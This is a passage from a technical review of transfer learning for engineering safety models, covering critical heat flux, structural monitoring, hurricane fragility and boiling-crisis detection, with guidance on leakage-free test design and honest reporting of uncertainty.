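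Physics can also make the source data more relevant before any fine-tuning. In *Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation*, Yahagi, Obuchi and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of catalysts from quantum-mechanical calculations. They averaged the calculated values over the atomic structures likely to occur at each experimental condition, then used a relation from chemistry to convert them into the measured quantity. They report that using fewer than ten target measurements in the conversion step gave an error about ten times smaller than that of a model trained from scratch on more than 100. An engineer could similarly apply a spacer-grid formula to the tube data before adapting a model to bundles, though the benefit would depend on the formula.

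### Pretrained models for small tables

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many artificial prediction problems. The user supplies a table of measured cases and the inputs of a new case, and the network predicts that case's output without changing its weights. The engineer therefore does not need to choose a source dataset or fine-tune the network.

Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, tested version 3.5 of TabPFN on six chip-making datasets with 241 to 1,226 samples each. They never split a production lot between the reference data and the test data. TabPFN had the lowest error of nine models on all six datasets, even though the team tuned its competitors on the same test folds. Its lead over the best competitor ranged from 0.2% on etching to 30% on one diffusion process. It was much slower per prediction, which would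 matter in a reactor simulation that evaluates CHF at thousands of nodes. The datasets also had thousands of input columns, whereas a CHF table has about five.

The advantage can be larger with less data. On a memory-circuit problem with about 100 samples, *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026) reports errors of about 5% for TabPFN, 30% for a tuned Gaussian process and over 45% for a tuned neural network. But in tests that also used 100 training points, *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) found one function on which a Gaussian process had one-twentieth of TabPFN's error, and two others on which the difference was not statistically significant.

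None of these tests involved boiling, but TabPFN is easy enough to try that it belongs in any comparison with a fine-tuned network. An engineer could also use it to predict the error of the Biasi formula, which would add knowledge about tubes without pretraining on tube data. *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fine-tunes TabPFN on related steel-property tasks. For CHF, the 59 sources in the tube file could serve as the related tasks.

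## Evidence from structures, other fluids and other machines

Few teams have tried transfer learning on critical heat flux (CHF), but engineers have tried it on many other safety-related quantities, borrowing data from similar structures, other regions, other fluids and simulations. In these studies, unadapted models often failed badly, and adaptation usually helped a lot. The gain over a model trained from scratch is smaller and less certain, and hardly any studies held out a whole structure, rig or laboratory for testing.

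### Borrowing from a similar structure

Structural health monitoring uses sensors to detect damage in bridges, buildings and other structures. Many systems measure vibration, because damage that makes a structure less stiff lowers its natural frequencies, the frequencies at which it vibrates most readily.

To recognise damage, a classifier needs labelled examples, which are sensor records from structures whose condition someone has confirmed. In *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, a review of 68 studies, Zhang and Liang (2025) explain that these labels are scarce because structures rarely fail in a measurable or repeatable way, so nearly all the data come from healthy ones. An engineer can instead train a model on normal vibration and look for departures from it, but this reveals little about what is damaged or where. Temperature, wind and traffic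 also change the vibration and can mask damage.

Population-based structural health monitoring pools data from many structures, so that damage found in one bridge helps to identify damage in another. Engineers first have to put the frequencies on a common scale. One method, normal condition alignment, needs only healthy data from the target:

aligned value = source mean + source spread × (target value − target mean) ÷ target spread

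The means and spreads (standard deviations) come from records of the healthy bridges. Suppose the source bridge's first natural frequency averages 20 Hz with a spread of 0.4 Hz, and the target's averages 24 Hz with a spread of 0.6 Hz. A target reading of 22.8 Hz is two spreads below normal, so it becomes 19.2 Hz on the source scale. The method assumes that the same damage shifts both bridges by the same number of spreads, which engineers can't confirm from healthy data. They also compare the structures' vibration shapes, because one bridge's third frequency may belong to a different motion from another's.

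In *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on three laboratory bridges, each 3 m long with supports in different places. They imitated damage by attaching masses of 21.6 g or 64.4 g to a 30 kg deck. The three datasets had 356, 210 and 66 records, of which 39, 27 and 30 were taken with a mass attached. Their method starts from the aligned source data and selects the target records for which the model's predictions are least certain, and an engineer labels only those.

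When transferred between the two larger datasets, the classifier performed nearly as well with 10% to 12% of the target records labelled as one trained on every label. A model trained from scratch with the same kind of selection used labels for 23% to 32% of the records. The transferred model could also recognise some kinds of damage before anyone had seen them on the target bridge, which a model trained from scratch can't do.

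Negative transfer occurred on the third bridge. Only 14 healthy records were available for the initial alignment, and some random selections of those records gave a badly wrong scale. When the first bridge was the source, the worst tenth of 100 repeats scored below the from-scratch model at some stages. When Poole's team used a setting that held the model close to its initial alignment, new labels could no longer correct a poor alignment, and the average final score was slightly below that of the from-scratch model. A strong penalty that holds a fine-tuned network near its source weights carries the same risk.

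Each repeat split the target records at random, so the classifier was tested on the same bridge that supplied its labels. That is appropriate for monitoring a single bridge. However, each test set was a fifth of the 66 records, or only about 13 cases, roughly six of them with an added mass. Added mass is also an imperfect substitute for a crack, because it lowers the frequencies without reducing stiffness.

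### Chains of intermediate structures

Dardeno and colleagues handled structures too different for direct transfer by building computer models of intermediate structures. They trained a classifier on the source structure and used it to label data from the first intermediate one. They then trained a new classifier on those labels, used it to label the next structure, and repeated this until they reached the target. In a simulated example, direct transfer from a two-span to a three-span bridge distinguished healthy from damaged states with less than 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A chain of 16 intermediate models raised the accuracy above 99.9%.

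Their second example used real measurements for both the source and the target. The source was a small aluminium "bridge", a deck on three columns. The target was an "aeroplane" made from the same deck and columns, with the middle column moved and a fuselage added. The task was to classify the structure as healthy, damaged by a slot in the deck, or damaged by a slot in a column. Direct transfer with the better of two classifiers was 61% to 67% accurate, depending on the sensor. A classifier that recognises healthy records but puts both kinds of damage in one class would score 64%.

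Four intermediate models raised the accuracy to 100% at six of the seven sensors. Adding a fifth, in a region where the vibration changed abruptly from one model to the next, cut it to between 36% and 52%. Dardeno's team had expected trouble there because the main vibration patterns of neighbouring models became less alike. Engineers can compare these patterns without damage labels from the target, so a sudden drop in similarity is a useful warning sign.

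The 100% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 50 records for each condition were noisy copies of what appear to be five hammer strikes, and both rigs shared their main parts. The experiment also had no classifier trained from scratch for comparison, since the method assumes that the target has no labelled damage. The experiment shows that a chain can work, but it doesn't give an error rate for a real structure.

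### Borrowing from another region

A *fragility curve* gives the probability that a structure will suffer a given level of damage at each hazard intensity, such as wave height or ground acceleration. Many regions have no curves of their own, so engineers often borrow them from elsewhere. *Bridging Data Gaps in Structural Fragility Modeling through Transfer Learning* (Saeednejad and Padgett, 2026) checked how well borrowed models predicted the damage in three real disasters.

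The first test used 27 steel-girder bridge spans in the path of Hurricane Katrina, five of which failed. The source data were 237 simulated spans from the Houston–Galveston area, about 54% of which failed. Saeednejad and Padgett kept the 52 simulated spans that resembled the real ones and whose outcomes agreed with a simple model of the real data. They then used cross-validation, predicting each fifth of the real spans with a model trained on the other real spans and the 52 simulated ones.

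| | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.514 | 0.340 |
| From scratch | 0.655 | 0.226 |
| With selected source data | 0.725 | 0.190 |
| Same 18.5% forecast for every span | 0.500 | 0.151 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a failed span a higher probability of failure than a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Five failures and 22 survivors make 110 pairs, and the gain over the from-scratch model is equivalent to ranking about eight more of them correctly. The selection step also appears to have used the outcomes of all 27 spans, including those later used for testing, which would inflate the result.

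The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for failure and 0 for survival. The last row of the table, calculated for comparison, shows that assigning every span the observed failure rate of 18.5% would have given a better Brier score than any of the three models. Transfer may therefore have improved the ranking of the spans, but the probabilities, which are what a fragility curve consists of, were still poor. This may be partly because training gave extra weight to failures, which pushes predicted probabilities up.

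The second test covered 324 houses hit by Hurricane Ian in Florida. The borrowed model used surge depth and wave height. An extended version added the age of the house and its distance from the shore. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Failed houses found (of 102) | Other houses wrongly flagged (of 222) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0 | 0 |
| From scratch | 96 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned | 67 | 30 |
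| Fine-tuned, extended | 93 | 18 |

The unadapted model detected none of the failures, but its accuracy was still 68.5% because most houses survived. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy to 80%, compared with 48% for a model trained from scratch, but the fine-tuned model missed 35 failures while the from-scratch model missed six. The from-scratch model is the better of the two if missing a failure is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The extended model, which has two extra inputs, is clearly the best overall. However, the comparison doesn't appear to include a from-scratch model with the same inputs, so the extended model's advantage may come from the inputs and not from transfer.

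In the third test, the team combined three existing models for older concrete bridges and adjusted the combined model using damage data from the 2001 Nisqually earthquake in Washington State. Its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 74.2% for a model trained from scratch and 38.7% to 61.3% for the unadapted models. These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 31 bridges. If so, the combined model was right about two more bridges than the model trained from scratch.

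To identify when direct transfer will fail, Saeednejad and Padgett recommend comparing the distribution of each input and the correlations between inputs across the two datasets, and measuring the overall distance between the datasets. These checks detect covariate shift but not conditional shift. This limitation matters in the Katrina data, where selecting simulated spans only by how closely they resembled the real ones, without checking their outcomes against the real data, gave an AUC of 0.52, about the same as using the unadapted model.

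When failures are rare, they give them more weight in training, keep a similar share of them in each test group and report measures that reveal missed failures. For the houses, they also used a hierarchical model that shares information between groups with different floor heights. These steps are sensible, but the Katrina scores suggest that a model trained with extra weight on failures needs its probabilities checked afterwards.

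### Borrowing from another fluid or machine

Critical flow is the greatest rate at which a fluid can escape through a crack or short channel, however low the pressure outside. It is unrelated to critical heat flux. Engineers need it to assess leaks of supercritical carbon dioxide, a dense fluid used in some power cycles and in carbon storage. In *Utilizing Transfer Learning for Enhanced Prediction of Supercritical CO2 Critical Flows*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a small network on 630 water measurements and fine-tuned it on 252 carbon dioxide measurements from five groups of experimenters. They tested it on 65 measurements from a sixth group.

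The fine-tuned network had a mean error of 8.05% on the sixth group's data. This is the most independent test among the studies here, because a different laboratory may have different instruments, channels and practices. It still tests only interpolation, because the sixth group's pressures, temperatures and channel sizes lie within the ranges covered by the other five.

The advantage over training from scratch is harder to judge. Liao and colleagues plot the from-scratch network's predictions for the sixth group, but the 14.0% error they report is for its training data, where the fine-tuned network's error was 5.54%. Doubling the from-scratch network's largest layers cut its training error to 5.99% but worsened its predictions for the sixth group. Liao and colleagues also compared several designs on the sixth group's data, so the choice of design was not independent of the test.

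The water and carbon dioxide data barely overlap. The network's inputs include the ratio of the pressure to the fluid's critical pressure, above which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. This ratio was above 1 in all the carbon dioxide tests but in only seven of the 630 water tests. The result suggests that source data can provide useful starting weights even where the inputs differ greatly, as long as there are a few hundred target measurements to correct those weights.

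Freezing too many layers also made the network less accurate. With seven of its nine layers frozen, the error on the sixth group's data was 31.5%. With three to six frozen, it was between 7.2% and 9.5%, with no clear trend. *HyBattNet* (2025) similarly reports that a network for predicting battery life did very poorly when its three main blocks were all frozen. Models moved between two battery datasets without any adaptation did worse than predicting the average life.

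### Recognising the boiling crisis from images

In pool boiling, a heated surface sits in a pool of liquid instead of a forced flow. A camera can show when a layer of vapour covers the surface, so a network can learn to recognise the boiling crisis from images. *Deep learning strategies for critical heat flux detection in pool boiling* describes a network pretrained on one set of images and fine-tuned on a small part of another.

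| | Accuracy | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1% of the second dataset | 85.10% | 0.3237 |
| Fine-tuned, 1% of the second dataset | 94.79% | 0.0997 |
| From scratch, under 0.05% of a third dataset | 85.91% | 0.1263 |
| Fine-tuned, under 0.05% of a third dataset | 95.31% | 0.0016 |

The false negative rate is the share of crisis images that the network classifies as safe. At a rate of 0.0997, the fine-tuned network misses about one in ten, which is not apparent from its 94.79% accuracy. If about 38% of the images show a crisis, as in a later paper that appears to use the same dataset, then nearly three quarters of the network's errors are missed crises.

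Whether one miss in ten is dangerous depends on how the misses are distributed. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. At 3,000 frames per second, the speed of the camera in the later paper, 300 consecutive misses last only a tenth of a second. If the misses were independent instead, the chance of missing five images in a row would be about 1 in 100,000, and an alarm based on several images would be very reliable. A safety engineer therefore needs to know how often the system would miss a whole crisis or detect it too late, which can't be worked out from the miss rate per image alone.

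Answering that question would take many separate experiments. The later paper, *A Framework for Generalizing Critical Heat Flux Detection Models* (2022), took each of its two public datasets from a single YouTube video. If the earlier study used the same videos, its random sampling put frames from the same experiment in both the training and the test data. In that case, the scores show that a few labelled frames help to classify the rest of the same video, but they are little evidence of how well the model would work on a new experiment.

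Without adaptation, the later paper's classifiers failed on new rigs. One that scored 99% on its own video missed all 124 crisis images in the second video's test set and all 1,216 in the third dataset. The team then trained a second network, without labels from the new rigs, to make the new images look like the old ones. With this change, the classifier found 118 of the 124 crisis images in the second video's test set but raised false alarms on 89 of 200 safe ones. On the third dataset it found 1,109 of 1,216, with false alarms on 132 of 1,172 safe images. This is a large improvement, but a protection system that raised false alarms on 44% of safe images, as this one did on the second video, would be impractical.

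*A novel visual data-based diagnostic approach for estimation of regime transition* (2025) points out that surface roughness, surface material and fluid properties affect both how the bubbles look and how heat leaves the surface. These physical differences can therefore cause conditional shift between two rigs, in addition to differences in lighting and camera angle.

### From simulation to measurement

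Simulations can provide almost unlimited source data, but many studies that use them this way also use simulations as the target. In *AB-UPT* (2025), pretraining on one type of car simulation cut the test error by 40% on another type that is more accurate but needs far more computation. This shows that data from one type of simulation can replace some of the data from another. The study used no wind-tunnel data, so it does not show that either type matches a real car.

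Even between simulations, transfer can reduce the average error but increase the error in the quantity of interest. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) fine-tuned a network trained on sport utility vehicles to model trucks. Its error in surface pressure was 8.9% to 23.4% lower than that of a network trained from scratch, but with 100 truck cases its error in drag was 8.4% higher. Drag is the sum of pressure and friction over the whole surface, so small errors of the same sign can produce a larger error in drag than large errors that cancel.

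The from-scratch model also needs suitable training settings. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) used a learning rate 20 times higher for from-scratch networks than for fine-tuned ones, because random initial weights have to change more during training. Training both at the lower rate would have made transfer look better than it was.

Some teams do use real measurements. *Fusion of Simulation and Experiment Data for Hypersonic Flow Field Prediction* (2025) fine-tuned a simulation-trained network on wind-tunnel photographs that show changes in air density. The network then agreed better with measured surface pressure, and this improvement is more convincing because the photographs recorded a different quantity. *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) froze a simulation-trained aircraft model and added a correction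 learned from wind-tunnel pressures, much as a hybrid CHF model corrects a formula. The paper tested the corrected model on measurements at two wing angles withheld from training.

*RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It pairs laboratory measurements of four water flows and a flame with simulations of the same conditions, and splits the data by operating condition so that the test conditions are new. Networks trained on real measurements had between 9% and 79% lower relative error on real flows than networks trained only on simulations. Pretraining on simulations and then fine-tuning on measurements usually reduced the error slightly further.

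### Do large pretrained physics models help?

Hu and colleagues also tested DPOT, a network with more than 500 million weights that its developers had pretrained on simulations of many physical systems. The table compares its root-mean-square errors on real measurements with those of U-Net, a common image-processing network with 23 million weights and no such general pretraining.

| Flow | U-Net, measurements only | U-Net, matching simulations first | DPOT, measurements only | DPOT, matching simulations first |
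|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past a cylinder | 0.0700 | 0.0632 | 0.0390 | 0.0394 |
| Past a controlled cylinder | 0.0080 | 0.0079 | 0.0084 | 0.0085 |
| Past a vibrating cylinder | 0.0085 | 0.0084 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 |
| Past a foil | 0.0100 | 0.0094 | 0.0105 | 0.0109 |

DPOT was far better than U-Net on the plain cylinder but slightly worse on the other three flows. Even on the plain cylinder, another small network, with 8 million weights, reached 0.0403 after pretraining on the matching simulations. Those simulations helped U-Net in all four cases, but DPOT did slightly worse with them in three. General pretraining on simulations can help with real measurements, but a small network trained on the right data is a strong alternative.

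A still larger model, Walrus, did very badly before adaptation. It has 1.3 billion weights and was pretrained on 19 kinds of simulation. *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same real cylinder flow, scaling the error so that predicting the average flow everywhere would give an error of about 1.

| Passes through the real data | Walrus | Walrus, cylinder simulations first |
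|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.902 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 0.484 | 0.371 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.318 |

Without adaptation, Walrus was much worse than a constant guess. Training on cylinder simulations first helped greatly at the start of training on real data, but only modestly after long training. The remaining benefit was almost entirely in predictions many time steps ahead, and the one-step errors were identical. The experiment can't show that the general pretraining was worthwhile, because each setting was run only once and no small network was trained from scratch for comparison.

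Walrus normally rescales each input by that input's own typical size, and this seemingly minor choice caused one failure. The fine-tuned model predicted an almost motionless flow, even after 40 passes through real data in which vortices kept forming behind the cylinder. Rescaling everything by the same dataset-wide values fixed the problem.

Adaptation also made the model less accurate on data it had learned earlier. Training on the cylinder simulations raised the error on one of the original simulation sets 35-fold, and training on real data then raised the error on the cylinder simulations about eightfold. Mixing just 1% of simulated data into the real data reversed more than 65% of that second increase. An engineer fine-tuning a CHF network for bundles could mix in tube data in the same way.

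Mian and colleagues also describe a more encouraging case, in which an earlier team fine-tuned Walrus on a handful of simulations of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one. The model then predicted a mixing rate within the range seen in laboratory experiments, although it had never been trained on experimental data. Training on simulations that contain the right physics can evidently be enough to predict some quantities, but only a comparison with measurements can show which ones.

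### The pattern and the missing failures

Unadapted models often failed in ways that an engineer could overlook. The hurricane model predicted no failures but still had respectable accuracy, and the boiling classifiers classified every new image as safe. Both errors understate the danger. The tube models that Furlong and colleagues applied to rod bundles did much better, perhaps because tubes and bundles involve the same fluid and similar physics.

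Adaptation usually beat training from scratch when target data were scarce, but the margin often depended on a few cases. The exceptions arose because the initial alignment was poor, an intermediate structure was badly placed, too many layers were frozen, or predictions improved on average but not for the quantity of interest. An engineer can check for each of these problems before relying on a model, though most of the checks need some target measurements.

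Published studies probably overstate the benefit, because teams are less likely to write up a transfer that didn't work. Suppose transfer makes no difference on average, but the measured gain varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If teams publish only the positive results, the published gains will average 2.4 points. A review can't correct for this if it draws only on published papers, as Zhang and Liang's did.

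Incomplete reporting adds to the problem. Zhang and Liang found that differences in data, measures and test procedures make studies hard to compare, and that many studies neglect uncertainty. Shateri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* that only a minority of combustion studies give full error measures across several facilities and operating conditions. Papers do report failures, but often as side results. For example, Hu and colleagues summarise pretraining on simulations as a consistent improvement, although their detailed results include several small losses.

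The bias probably affects some findings more than others. Authors have good reason to report that an unadapted model failed, because it makes their adapted model look better. They have less reason to carefully tune a model trained from scratch, or to publish when it performs better than the adapted one. The published studies are therefore stronger evidence against using a source model unchanged than for fine-tuning it instead of training from scratch.

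## Designing a test that reveals failure

The published evidence that fine-tuning beats training from scratch is thin, so engineers have to test each transferred model themselves. A useful test is one that a poor model would fail, and that depends mostly on decisions they make before training anything:

1. Write down the intended use and the acceptance criteria.
2. Reserve the final test data before tuning any model or choosing a source.
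3. Split the data by facility or test article (a single tube, channel or bundle), not by individual measurement.
4. Make every other choice, including the source, the inputs and the number of layers to retrain, in an inner loop that never touches the reserved data.
5. Train the chosen model and its competitors, open the final test once, and report all the results.

A model's intended use might be to predict critical heat flux (CHF) in five-by-five bundles with a new spacer grid, at 10 to 16 MPa and 1,000 to 4,000 kg/m²s, using local conditions from the flow code CTF. Specifying the code matters because its mixing assumptions alone can change the prediction. The criteria might require that predictions be no more than 2% too high on average, that at most 5% of them be more than 10% too high, and that the average for each test article be no more than 5% too high. These limits are illustrative,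 since the real ones depend on the design margin.

An engineer who sees the results before choosing a performance measure may pick the one that makes the model look best, even without meaning to. Roth (2026) found in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that changing the performance measure changed the ranking of models on 31% of 2,047 classification datasets. Using the final test data only once guards against a similar temptation. If the model fails and the engineer revises it, the same data can't independently test the revision, so a second attempt needs new measurements.

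### Which measurements to hold out

Data leakage occurs when a model's development uses information that would not be available for the real prediction. Whether a split leaks therefore depends on the model's intended use (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). The random split of the rectangular-channel tests is fair for a model that will be used only on those four channels, but it leaks if engineers plan to use the model on a fifth.

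Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 10%, and 30% of their variance comes from features of each test article that the inputs omit, such as surface finish. A random split puts some tests of every article in the training data. A flexible network can then identify an article from its dimensions and learn its offset, which reduces the standard deviation of the test errors to about 8.4%. On a new article, it is still 10%. If the omitted features account for 80% of the variance, the two figures are 4.5% and 10%. Holding out whole articles measures the error on new articles, and holding out whole facilities also captures differences in instruments and procedures.

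Source labels in a database don't always identify a facility. Le Corre and colleagues list 59 sources for the tube file. Seven are named Becker and four Zenkevich, and these eleven supply 45% of the measurements. Five of the Becker entries cite the same 1965 report, so holding out one of them would leave closely related tests in the training data. Another 384 measurements come from "unknown sources" and can't be assigned to any laboratory.

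Searching for near-identical measurements on both sides of the split is also worthwhile. *bioLeak* (2026) found more than 21,000 near-duplicate pairs in public gene-expression data, even with whole studies held out, probably because some patients' samples appeared in several studies.

### What 60 clustered points are worth

Errors on the same article tend to go in the same direction, so 60 measurements from four articles contain less information than 60 independent ones. If each article supplies m measurements, and errors on the same article have a correlation of ρ, then

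effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 15 measurements on each of four test articles and a within-article correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent measurements is 60 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.3) = 11.5. More measurements on the same four articles would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 4 ÷ 0.3 = 13.3. Spreading the 60 measurements evenly over 20 articles would raise it to 37.5.

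The staged Biasi hybrid had a mean error of 5.03% on 60 channel tests. If the tests were independent, the sampling uncertainty was about ±1.7 points. If 15 tests came from each of four channels and the correlation between tests in the same channel (ρ) was 0.3, it would be ±3.9 points. Four channels give only a rough idea of how much channels vary, and allowing for that widens the uncertainty to ±6.4 points, more than the mean error. The two wider figures apply to claims about channels in general. For new conditions in the same four channels, the 60 tests give a much more precise estimate.

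With only four articles, an engineer can train on three, test on the fourth and repeat until each has been the test article once. To choose the settings in each round, the engineer repeats this process within the three training articles. Comparing 80 candidate configurations this way takes 4 × 3 × 80 = 960 training runs, which is manageable for small networks. The test results estimate how well the whole procedure works on a new article. However, the chosen settings may differ between rounds, and no article is left to test the final model, which is trained on all four.

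Holding out one article from the start tests the final model, but only on that article. The best option is to build a fifth article and test it after freezing the model. Winning on all four existing articles is weak evidence that one method is better than another, because if the two are equally good, each has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so by luck.

### Leaks that transfer learning adds

Large compilations often include smaller datasets, so a source file may already contain the target measurements. Engineers should search for them by laboratory, dimensions and test conditions, and remove them before pretraining. A base formula can also leak information about the target data if its developers fitted it to the target tests.

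Such a leak can also favour the older method. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) compared learned models with a CHF lookup table on 1,439 tube measurements, most of which had been used to build the table. The table did slightly better on the tube measurements, but the learned models did better on 378 measurements from annuli and 48 from heated plates.

Near-duplicate runs are another risk, because experimenters often repeat a test or change one setting slightly. In *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), a study of solar cells, 56.9% of the test devices in a random split had a duplicate in the training data. A simple lookup table had a mean absolute error of 2.643%. Removing the duplicates raised the error to 3.793%, the same as predicting the training median for every device, so the table's apparent skill came entirely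 from the duplicates.

Choosing the source by its final test score inflates that score, and the bias is harder to spot because no measurement appears twice. Suppose ten candidate sources are equally good and each test score has a standard error of 2 points, as in the 60-point example. If the scores were independent, the best of the ten would look about 3 points too good on average. Scores on the same test data are usually correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Choosing the number of frozen layers, the stopping point or the random seed by test score causes the same problem.

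Fitting the input scaling on all the data, test points included, is the leak that textbooks stress most. It is easy to avoid, but it seems to do little harm. Roth measured how much several leaks raised the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Rows of data | Scaling fitted on all data | Best of several models by test score | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
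| 500 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.059 |

Choosing a model by its test score therefore does the most damage when data are scarce, as they usually are in transfer learning. The sizes of these effects won't carry over directly to CHF, because they were measured on yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with independent rows. They are also somewhat uncertain, since the gain from picking the best of ten seeds was only 0.016 in a separate experiment.

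### How much a grouped split can lower a score

Pipeline leak detection shows what can happen when a test ignores groups. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a classifier that an earlier study had reported as 100% accurate. The classifier used pressure readings from a 6 m pipe carrying air and water to distinguish no leak, one leak and two leaks. The full dataset covered 15 flow conditions, each a different combination of gas and liquid speed, with a 30-second recording of each leak state per condition. Overlapping windows turned each recording into 52 samples, so the 2,340 samples came from only 15 flow conditions.

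| Accuracy | With flow speeds as inputs | Without flow speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on later readings from the same conditions | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| Tested on conditions left out of training | 62.6% | 59.1% |

Holding out whole conditions lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while removing the flow speeds lowered it by less than 5. In the strictest test, the classifier raised false alarms on 34.1% of the samples without a leak and missed 10.2% of those with one.

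Extrapolation could explain part of this drop, but only the four corner conditions in the grid of gas and liquid speeds lie beyond all the others. Even if the classifier had only guessed on those four, its average accuracy on the other 11 would have been about 68%. Accuracy also fell in a separate acoustic dataset, from 96.8% to 33.7%, which is about the level of guessing, although that test had only four groups.

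A cleaner way to measure the effect of leakage is to train a model once and score it on two test sets, one with leakage and one without, so that only the test data differs. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) did this for bearing faults and also found that leakage inflated the scores.

Tuning splits need the same grouping as the final test. Suleiman and colleagues held out whole conditions for their final scores but split the windows at random when tuning, which let overlapping samples fall in both the training and validation sets. This did little harm because tuning changed the accuracy by only about 2.3 points, but they recommend grouping the tuning data too.

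### Four models to beat

A transferred model needs several competitors, because each comparison isolates a different possible reason for its score.

| Competitor | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|
| Correlation or table now in use | There is no accuracy gain to justify a replacement |
| Model trained from scratch | The source data did not help |
| Unadapted source model | Fine-tuning on target data did not help |
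| Hybrid model trained from scratch | The formula can replace the source data |

Each learned model compared with the transferred model should get the same tuning effort and target training data. If the transferred model uses a base formula, the hybrid model trained from scratch must use the same one. All the models also need the same flow calculation, as in the bundle assessment by Furlong and colleagues.

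### Signed errors, tails and weak regions

The basic quantity to report is the signed relative error, (predicted CHF − measured CHF) ÷ measured CHF, which is positive when the model is non-conservative. Its average shows the bias, but the share of large positive errors matters more for safety. Small tests can easily miss such errors. An error that occurs in 5% of cases has a 23% chance of not appearing in a test of 29 independent points, the number Furlong and colleagues used to test their annulus models.

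Models with nearly equal average accuracy can behave very differently. In the pipeline audit, a neural network was 58.4% accurate and the main classifier was 59.1% accurate, but the network raised false alarms half as often, on 16.4% of the samples without a leak. It also missed slightly fewer leaks.

Results also need a breakdown by region and geometry. The local hybrid table was the best model overall in the bundle assessment, but not in the largest bundles:

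| Share of errors above 25% | Four-by-four bundles | Five-by-five bundles |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 lookup table | 53.6% | 37.7% |
| Hybrid table, local | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| Network alone, semilocal | 36.6% | 27.1% |

For five-by-five bundles, the hybrid table had almost as many large errors as the plain table. The semilocal network would have been the better choice, but an engineer who looked only at the overall ranking would not have picked it.

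The median error within a region can hide large individual errors. Furlong and colleagues divided the cases into 12 ranges of pressure, mass flux, quality and temperature. The hybrid table's median signed error stayed within 10% in nearly all of them, even though 29% of its predictions were off by more than 25%. For a safety model, it is more useful to report a high percentile of the signed error in each region, such as the 95th, and the number of test articles behind it.

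Tests of physical trends can cover conditions where no measurements exist. The engineer varies one input, holds the others fixed and checks whether the prediction changes in a plausible way. In a bundle, for example, the increase in CHF from a spacer grid should fade with distance downstream. Smoothness alone is a poor criterion, because Le Corre and colleagues note that CHF drops steeply at a quality of about 0.4 under some conditions.

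### Seeds, splits and test samples

A model's score can vary with the random seed used in training, the articles chosen for training, and the articles chosen for the test. A single "±" often covers only one or two of these sources of variation.

Furlong and colleagues trained each tube model 20 times, with new seeds and new training and validation samples each time. The semilocal hybrid table's mean error was 8.29 ± 0.13%. Like the narrow intervals in the rectangular-channel study, this interval omits the uncertainty from the choice of test points. That uncertainty alone would add roughly ±0.6 percentage points if the test points were independent, and more if errors cluster by laboratory.

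Cross-validation doesn't automatically solve the problem. The usual method for computing confidence intervals treats the scores from different folds as independent, although their training data overlap. Roth found that intervals intended to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores, without dividing by the square root of the number of folds, raised this to about 87%.

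It is better to report the three kinds of variation separately. The engineer can change only the seed, then only the training articles, and finally resample whole test articles to see how much the average depends on a few of them. With only four test articles, resampling works poorly and listing the four scores is more honest. The engineer should also test every competing model on the same articles and compare their scores on each one, because the differences between models are usually more certain than the scores.

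### An international blind test

Many machine-learning studies of CHF have used small or proprietary datasets, which makes them hard to compare. According to *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025), this is why the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up its benchmark. Participants trained models on the public tube file, then predicted CHF for 560 tests whose results only the organisers knew. The organisers also withheld the inlet temperature and subcooling, because participants could otherwise have calculated the CHF from the heat balance.

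Le Corre and colleagues presented preliminary results in September 2025 for 48 models from 31 institutions. About 250 of the blind tests were outside the range of the training data. Of these, 219 used tubes wider than 16 mm, and 34 had mass fluxes above 8,000 kg/m²s.

| Data | Errors of the best models compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Public tube file | 3 to 5 times lower |
| Blind tests within the training range | 2 to 3 times lower |
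| Blind tests in wider tubes | Up to 2 times lower |
| Blind tests at higher mass flux | No comparison, because the table stops at 8,000 kg/m²s |

The public file includes the data that participants used for training, so the blind results are a fairer test of the models. They are good evidence that, within the training range, learned models can predict CHF in new tube tests better than the table. But the 560 blind tests come from only four datasets. If each dataset supplied an equal share and errors within a dataset had a correlation of 0.3, the 560 tests would provide about as much information as 13 independent tests.

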